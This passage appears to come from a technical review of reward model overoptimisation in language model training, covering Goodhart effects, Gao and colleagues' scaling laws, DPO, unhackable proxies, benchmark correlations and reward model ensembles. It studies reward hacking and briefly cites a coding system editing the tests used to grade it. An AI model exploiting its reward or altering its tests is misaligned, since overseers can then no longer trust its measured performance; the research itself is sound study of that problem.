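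Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in generated grids, random environments and branching trees. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. They collected 30,400 data points and counted any fall, however small. The percentage depends on which environments and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for language models. But falls were common even though nobody had designed these proxies to fail.

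Their stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's arrow

The left side of the inequality is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, which shrinks as the direction of travel turns away from the proxy's arrow. The rule stops training once going further would lower at least one possible true reward within an angle θ of the proxy. In the walking example, the true direction is 45 degrees from the proxy, so the threshold is 0.71 for an arrow of length 1. Walking north-east gains 1 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. If the fence drops one step south for every two steps east, following it gains only 0.32, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the walker at the fence.

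This protection sacrifices reward. If the designers had wanted her to go east, which is also 45 degrees from north-east, following the fence would have helped, but the rule would still have stopped her. In the experiments, Karwowski and colleagues found that the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. If developers set θ too low, the policy can in the worst case do as badly as it would without the rule. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately they estimate how wrong the proxy is, although they could base that estimate on expert judgements of the true reward.

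Without a stopping rule, optimisation stays harmless if the true reward also improves along every face the policy follows. This is more likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, but a proxy at a fairly large angle can still be safe if the policy never reaches a face along which the true reward falls.

### Causal effects: changing what the measure means

Manheim and Garrabrant's causal effect occurs when someone intervenes in the system, rather than just selecting among existing outputs, and the intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. They give the example of a planner who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one place slow the wind, so the measurements no longer describe the site, even if the planner understood the old relationship perfectly.

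The simplest case is metric manipulation, which changes the measure directly. A teacher who alters her students' marks raises the average without teaching them anything. A coding system that edited the tests used to grade it would be doing the same. A subtler case arises when two measures share a cause. If two tests both depend partly on exam technique, a teacher who drills all her students in technique may raise both sets of marks. Her students then differ less in the skill that linked the two tests, so a student's mark in one becomes a worse guide to her mark in the other.

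El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose suggestions change what its users want. Users say whether they would like more or less of something, but their answers drift towards whatever they have already seen. The satisfaction measure used to choose a recommendation algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, measured satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its true satisfaction was 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It does show how a test on fixed data could miss a problem that arises only after the algorithm begins to influence its users.

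Causal effects do no harm when an intervention raises the proxy only by raising the goal. For example, teaching a subject raises marks by improving students' knowledge of it. Whether teaching exam technique also meets this condition depends on whether the school also wanted students to learn technique.

### Adversarial effects: other people's goals

An adversarial effect requires someone else who can influence the proxy and has a different goal. In the best-known example, which may be untrue, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it, so the number of cobras rose. The authorities had assumed that the reward could only reduce the number of cobras. Employers who pay staff according to a performance measure can face the same problem.

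This can happen without anyone being offered a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an agent who knows which measure someone else will use and exploits its errors in advance. Suppose an employer hires on interview scores, which reflect ability plus polish. An agency earns more from placing some candidates than others, so it puts forward candidates who are both profitable and polished. When the employer picks the highest scorers, it favours the agency's most profitable candidates. This works better for the agency the stricter the employer is, because polish makes up more of the difference among the top scorers.

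This makes past accuracy a poor guide to safety. In the regressional case, the errors don't depend on anyone's plans, and a developer can estimate their size from old data. Here, people can look for the errors once they know that a high score is rewarded, and errors that were rare in the old data may become common. Optimisation stays harmless only if those who benefit from a high score want what the designers want, or can influence the score only by doing what the designers want.

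## What happens to true performance as optimisation increases?

The true score can in principle keep rising, level off or fall, depending on the proxy's errors. To find out which happens in practice, researchers need enough human judgements at each level of optimisation to detect small differences, and collecting them is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a gold reward in place of human judges.

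### The founding experiment

Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following written instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

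As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. With a larger a, true performance climbs more steeply, and with a larger b, it peaks earlier and lower. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to extremal effects, where optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

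A formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves, so predicting new data is stronger evidence for it than fitting existing data. The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula was not tested this way, and it can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies that true performance rises infinitely steeply.

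The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for individual questions are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top answer out of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

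### A worked curve

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, so the true score is d − 0.2d². These are illustrative values, not measurements.

| n | KL (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The score peaks at d = 2.5, where its slope, 1 − 0.4d, is zero. That is a KL of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. In general, the peak is at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). The score falls back to its starting level at twice the peak's d, which is four times its KL.

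The peak is very flat. Best-of-64 achieves 92% of the largest possible gain with less than 5% of the samples needed to reach the peak, and best-of-60,000 still achieves 93%. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per question, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. If a better proxy halved b to 0.1, the peak would move to 200 billion samples, so in practice the true score would only rise.

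Reinforcement learning can optimise much further than best-of-n because it doesn't need to draw an enormous number of answers to each question. Under its formula, the score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at ln d = a/b. Between these two points, d grows by a factor of about 2.7 whatever the values of a and b, compared with 2 for best-of-n.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep *a* the same for every proxy and let only *b* vary. Researchers can therefore use results from proxies of some sizes to predict the peak for a proxy of another size.

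More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold labels little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement, while training once on 8,000 helped substantially. Data had a less regular effect on the two constants than proxy size did.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, which suggests that it was not much better at exploiting the proxy's errors.

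They also tested a KL penalty. It made training settle at a smaller KL, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. If developers do this over k equal steps in d, and a and b don't change, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional gain of b × d × ln k. Going from one round to three would then help as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold reward to test retraining and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three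 rounds.

### Why KL doesn't compare different optimisers

Best-of-n always draws from the reference policy, so doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.7 nats of KL once n is large. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadrupled it.

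Some of that movement may not improve quality. For example, learning to begin every answer with a phrase that the policy previously used one time in a hundred adds as much KL divergence as best-of-270 sampling. So a developer who found that performance under best-of-n peaked at 6 nats couldn't conclude that reinforcement learning should stop there.

The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Both methods directly increase the proxy score, so it is a reasonable measure of how hard each has optimised. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

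### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on people's comparisons without first training a reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It relies on the fact that, for any reward r, the policy with the best balance of average reward and KL penalty gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Rearranging gives

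r(y) = β × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. Developers can therefore train the policy directly to fit the raters' choices, and the policy serves as its own reward model.

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO remove the separate reward model, but not overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate tended to rise and then fall as KL increased. Models with loose KL limits often did best only a quarter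 of the way through their first pass over the training data. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, but the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula describes it better. Penalising long summaries changed the curve but didn't eliminate the fall.

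Rafailov and colleagues argue that performance falls because the comparisons constrain the policy so little. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and no rater has seen answer C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that produces A and B half the time each meets this condition, but so does one that always produces C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to outputs that weren't in the data.

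### How much gain the data can support

These experiments don't give developers a rule for how far to optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest average KL divergence allowed.

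In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent true score from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is suitable for any given prompt. The comparisons can be perfectly accurate or follow the Bradley-Terry model, but either way

average gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The first half of the proof concerns the KL budget. For any function f, its average under the optimised policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. Let f be t × (true score − μ), where t is any positive number. The reference policy chooses answers without regard to their true scores, so the average of exp(f) under it is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing everything by t gives

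average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. A similar argument for the largest draw gives the same expression as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

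Suppose σ = 1, p = 1% and M = 300,000. The data then support a gain of at most 4.2, and any KL budget beyond the first 8.7 nats is wasted. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum gain to only 4.7, or by about 12%. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow with log M, so ten times the data would justify another 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many answers. Developers don't know p, so they would still have to find the right starting budget by experiment.

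The ceiling levels off when the budget outgrows the data, but it doesn't fall. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of the ceiling. Their proof uses a proxy that equals the expected true score given the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder can't reduce the average true score, because the two scores are equal on average for any policy. Limited data alone therefore don't explain a fall in the true score; the reward model must also overrate the outputs that optimisation favours, compared with the best estimate the data allow.

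To test the theory, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. With accurate labels, the square root of log M explained at least 97% of the variation for every proxy. With Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, it still explained 95% to 96% for the smaller two proxies.

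The evidence for using the square root of log M is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm itself. Log M alone explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it fit slightly better than its square root when the labels were noisy. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so it is hard to distinguish from its square root. With accurate labels, however, the square root fit better for the larger proxies.

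These fits use the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n. They show how the height of the peak depends on the data, but not whether the true score falls or levels off after the peak. The theory also represents generalisation crudely, with the single number p. All the test prompts were new, so the proxies must have learned something about answers outside their training comparisons.

### When the answer can be checked

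Researchers can check maths and programming answers for correctness directly, without a gold reward model. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this for 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Best-of-n rarely lowered accuracy, and all the drops they found were in code generation.

They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two sets of maths questions. None of the four reward models they tested produced a statistically supported fall in accuracy when it received both the question and the answer. When they withheld the question, accuracy with one reward model peaked at n = 4 on the harder set and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 256.

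These results are encouraging, but best-of-32 applies only 2.5 nats of optimisation and best-of-256 only 4.5, compared with 10 in the founding experiment. Gui and colleagues prove that we can't tell from a fixed pool of answers what would happen with a larger n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily on some datasets and declines on others.

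### What human judges have found

A gold reward experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another model, so it can't detect faults that the two share. If the gold reward gives high scores to confident falsehoods, a policy that learns to produce them will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the difference between the gold labels and what people want, and that similarities between reward models may limit how well their results apply to real training.

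*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found a rise and fall in human ratings, though in less detail. OpenAI's researchers optimised policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With further optimisation, people preferred the summaries far less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse human ratings.

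Human raters can also disagree with the designers about quality. The same paper describes an earlier project in which raters gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. In the later project, the researchers trained the raters more closely, and the two groups agreed on 77% of a sample of comparisons.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a system for simulating human feedback and checks it against feedback from crowdworkers. With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation increased, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Optimisation still improved on the starting policy if it stopped in time. People preferred the starting policy's answers to those of an OpenAI model 44% of the time, compared with 51% for best-of-1,024 and 55% for reinforcement learning.

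The fall in true performance disappeared when a single GPT-4 judge supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, even though this judge agreed with people more closely than the simulated raters did. Relying on it would have led developers to optimise for too long. The simulated raters, which varied and included random errors, reproduced the fall. The researchers suggest that inconsistent human labels make the reward model worse and so contribute to overoptimisation. Noise can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found a fall with perfectly consistent labels. The GPT-4 experiment may also have shown no fall because it stopped before performance peaked.

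*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses human ratings to predict the start of the curve. It shows that for a small KL divergence, the gain is approximately A × d + B × d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This has the same form as the fitted best-of-n formula, but it is derived mathematically, and B can be positive or negative. A equals √2 times the standard deviation of the human ratings times their correlation with the proxy. If that correlation is 0.5, the curve therefore starts half as steep as it would with a perfectly correlated proxy.

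Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in collections of human-rated summaries, translations and stories. They then predicted how the average rating of the remaining items would change as they gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. In a separate test with DPO, the actual gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have produced at the same KL. A negative B means the gain is slowing, but doesn't predict a later fall. They checked their predictions only up to a KL of 0.10 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats the standard formula gives for best-of-2.

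## Does a more accurate reward model make optimisation safe?

Suppose a reward model correctly scores 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs but gives the top score to the other 0.1%, which are bad. Best-of-n sampling then returns a bad output whenever at least one appears among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Probability that best-of-n returns a bad output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
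| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

A tester who checked 1,000 random outputs would have a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones. With a reward model ten times as accurate, with one bad output in 10,000, the risk would reach 63% at n = 10,000 instead of n = 1,000, which is only 2.3 nats more optimisation. Greater accuracy gives developers more room to optimise, but each extra nat requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 2.7.

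### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe whatever route the optimisation takes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

where each term is the policy's average reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

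Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, only two trivial kinds of proxy are unhackable when the true reward isn't itself constant across policies. One gives every policy the same reward, so it never favours a worse policy. The other ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, but anyone who had it would have little need for a proxy.

This rules out even some proxies with perfect accuracy. Suppose a model has three possible answers.

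| Answer | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks every pair of answers correctly. But suppose a policy gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, which scores 6 on both the proxy and the true objective. Switching to a policy that always gives B raises the proxy score to 8 and lowers the true score to 5. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the order of the answers, while a policy's average score also depends on the gaps between their scores.

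The proof is short if a policy can choose at random between other policies at the start and follow that choice throughout. Suppose a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is then the best on both, and another is the worst on both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives every average reward in between. For any other policy, one mixture matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If these mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, so the rewards would be hackable. For each policy, the two mixtures must therefore be identical, so both rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose each action from the current state alone.

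The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy reward is within some small distance of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, as we might do to focus on what a good training method could plausibly produce. This is because each set contains every slight variation on some policy, which is the only condition used in the proof.

Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does help. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, because a combination with fewer clean rooms then never scores higher. But this proxy becomes hackable too if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the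 attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding a condition. If each policy is represented as a point, as in Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, the points must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any non-constant proxy ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

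Another way to weaken the requirement is to compare only the start and end of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just the reference policy and the optimal policy for the corrected proxy. If the optimised policy scores higher on the proxy, the proxy is unhackable as long as that policy is no worse than the reference policy under the true reward.

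Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only disagreement involves an excellent policy with a low proxy score, which training would probably never find. It also counts a pair as hackable when the possible loss is tiny. A hackable proxy may also do no harm in practice. In the three-answer example, full optimisation still ends at A. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, because the method uses only the ranking.

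### How small must the error be?

A small enough error on every output guarantees low regret. If the reward model is never wrong by more than e points, the regret from optimising it fully is at most 2e. The best policy's proxy score is at most e below its true score. The optimised policy's proxy score is at least as high, and its true score is at most e below that.

Testers usually measure the average error, which can hide a large error on a rare output. If an output has probability p under the reference policy and the average error is a, the error on that output could be as large as a/p. Suppose designers can tolerate a regret of 1 point, so no error may exceed half a point. If the rarest output has probability 1 in 1,000, the average error must be no more than 0.0005 points, which is demanding but possible. The equivalent for a language model is not achievable, because a 100-word answer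 in which every word had a probability of one half has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. A low average error is therefore enough in principle, but how low it must be depends on the rarest output that optimisation could favour.

A KL penalty changes this calculation. Suppose the bad output in 1,000 scores one point more than all the others, which score the same. The formula behind DPO gives it a probability after training of 0.3% with a penalty of β = 1, 13% with β = 0.2 and 96% with β = 0.1. A strong penalty can therefore keep a rare error rare, but a weak one has little effect. The penalty also holds back an excellent output just as much if it is equally rare and scores equally well.

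### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers can't list every rare error, so they choose reward models largely by benchmark accuracy. Several research groups have tested whether that accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be.

Wen and colleagues made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each took a turn as the gold reward while the others served as proxies. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and measured its gain in gold reward as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where the task is mostly to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used each model to choose among 16 answers to each question in maths, coding and other subjects.

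*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train policies against 17 reward models and compared the results with scores on an existing multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, and a new one, CARE. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Razin and colleagues used a gold reward to follow the early stages of training.

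| Source | Optimisation | Measured beforehand | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | Accuracy | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | Reinforcement learning | M-RewardBench accuracy | under 0.32 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | Reinforcement learning | CARE accuracy | over 0.77 |
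| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on three benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Correct choice with sound reasons | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |

Benchmarks predict best-of-n results fairly well, but they predict reinforcement learning results much less consistently. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments with 17 reward models, the starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward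 model rather than use the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training among the top reward models of 2024.

Even the high correlation for best-of-16 is weak evidence of safety under strong optimisation. Best-of-16 applies only 1.8 nats of optimisation, and with the reward model in the opening example it would return a bad output just 1.6% of the time. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which leaves out any later fall in performance. These results help developers choose a reward model for careful use, but they don't show how far a policy can be optimised before it deteriorates.

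Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different results when a policy is trained against them. Lai and colleagues compared two, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on all three benchmarks. The policy's reward rose steadily during training against either model, but its performance on independent tests collapsed with RRM-32B and kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

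The models' reasons for their choices may explain the difference. A reward model might correctly choose a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare each stated reason with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

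Training a reward model only for accuracy can make it more likely to reach correct choices for unsound reasons. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for choosing correctly, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the choice and the reasons were right reduced that share to 29.2%. The policy they trained averaged 53.9 across eight tests before training, 59.4 after training against the reward model rewarded for choices alone, and 61.7 after training against the one rewarded for both.

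The correlations above 0.9 are less certain than they look. They come from a small set of reward models, several of which Lai and colleagues trained themselves, and the one collapsed policy may account for much of the pattern. On one benchmark, the models' accuracies also ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which is too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. Wen and colleagues deliberately used reward models that differed far more in accuracy, which probably helps explain the higher correlations they found. But developers choosing among leading reward models usually face small differences like those in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

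### Accuracy and the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues found that a policy may learn very slowly from an accurate reward model, which is another reason why accuracy is a poor guide to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to produce, these adjustments are tiny, even if it ranks them perfectly.

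They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound tenfold.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues took the gold reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. This gave a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. When used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the training prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the gold reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average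 of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation for accuracy in the table depends partly on including the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that it can differ for other sets of reward models.

High reward variance speeds up learning but doesn't make it safer. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in true reward. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because a reward model that speeds up learning but is inaccurate stops raising the true reward sooner and may then lower it.

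### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models that each score the same output. If one member overrates an answer by chance, the others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The last is

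combined score = mean − λ × variance

where the variance is between members, and λ is a constant that the developers choose. The following example uses λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bad, one member notices | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Bad, no member notices | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

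The mean still ranks the first bad answer above the good one. The other two methods reject it because one member penalised the fault. None of the methods rejects the second bad answer, because the members agree on it. Adding more members would not help if they all made the same error.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five proxies. With 44-million-parameter proxies and accurate labels, all three methods of combining the proxies' scores raised the final gold score under best-of-12,500 by about 30% over the average for a single proxy. When the researchers reversed a random 25% of the labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Optimising the mean score then led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not. Part of these gains comes from avoiding a fall in the gold score, which developers could also have avoided by stopping optimisation against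 a single proxy earlier.

In reinforcement learning, optimising the ensemble's lowest score or its penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single proxy, prevention required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final gold score. Ensembles still helped when each proxy was about as large as the policy, so their benefit adds to the one Gao and colleagues measured from larger reward models.

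These experiments are a favourable test for ensembles because the labels were reversed at random. Different members may fit the resulting errors differently, so combining the members removes some of the damage. Real raters also make systematic errors, such as favouring agreement with the user, and every member trained on their labels can learn the same preference. The members in these experiments shared the same comparisons and pretrained model, and differed only in the random starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Using different pretrained models would reduce the errors that come from a shared starting point, but not the ones that come from shared labels.

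### Penalising uncertainty

The penalised mean treats disagreement as a sign that a score may be wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) also uses disagreement among raters, and gives rewards less weight when either kind of disagreement is high. This reduced reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in a simple grid world. Singha also tested the method on simulated robots, but used artificial raters and no language models. Fewer incidents don't necessarily mean a higher true score, because a policy can avoid hacking by attempting less. Singha describes the method's performance only as competitive with the alternatives when the reward has no built-in fault.

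Singha assumes that the expected size of a reward's error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. This assumption fails when the error is shared. For example, if all the raters like a false but confident answer and all the models learn to score it highly, the measured uncertainty is low but the error is large. Uncertainty penalties therefore protect best against unfamiliar outputs on which the models or raters disagree.

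### Collecting new comparisons as the policy moves

Fresh comparisons can expose some errors that every member of an ensemble shares. In the opening example, 100 outputs from the reference policy contain 0.1 bad ones on average, while 100 outputs selected by best-of-1,000 contain about 63. The error is then common enough for raters to find and label those outputs as worse, and developers can retrain the reward model on these labels.

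Razin and colleagues' experiments show why the source of the comparisons matters. They trained some reward models on outputs from the starting policy and others on an existing dataset of other models' outputs.

| Training comparisons | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the existing dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half from each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
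| All from the existing dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A benchmark based on the existing dataset would have ranked the last reward model highest. Yet reward models that did well on that dataset but poorly on the policy's outputs were poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, however, found that testing reward models on the policy's own outputs didn't consistently improve predictions of regret. They had created the errors in their reward models by reversing labels at random, so the errors may have been similar across different models' outputs.

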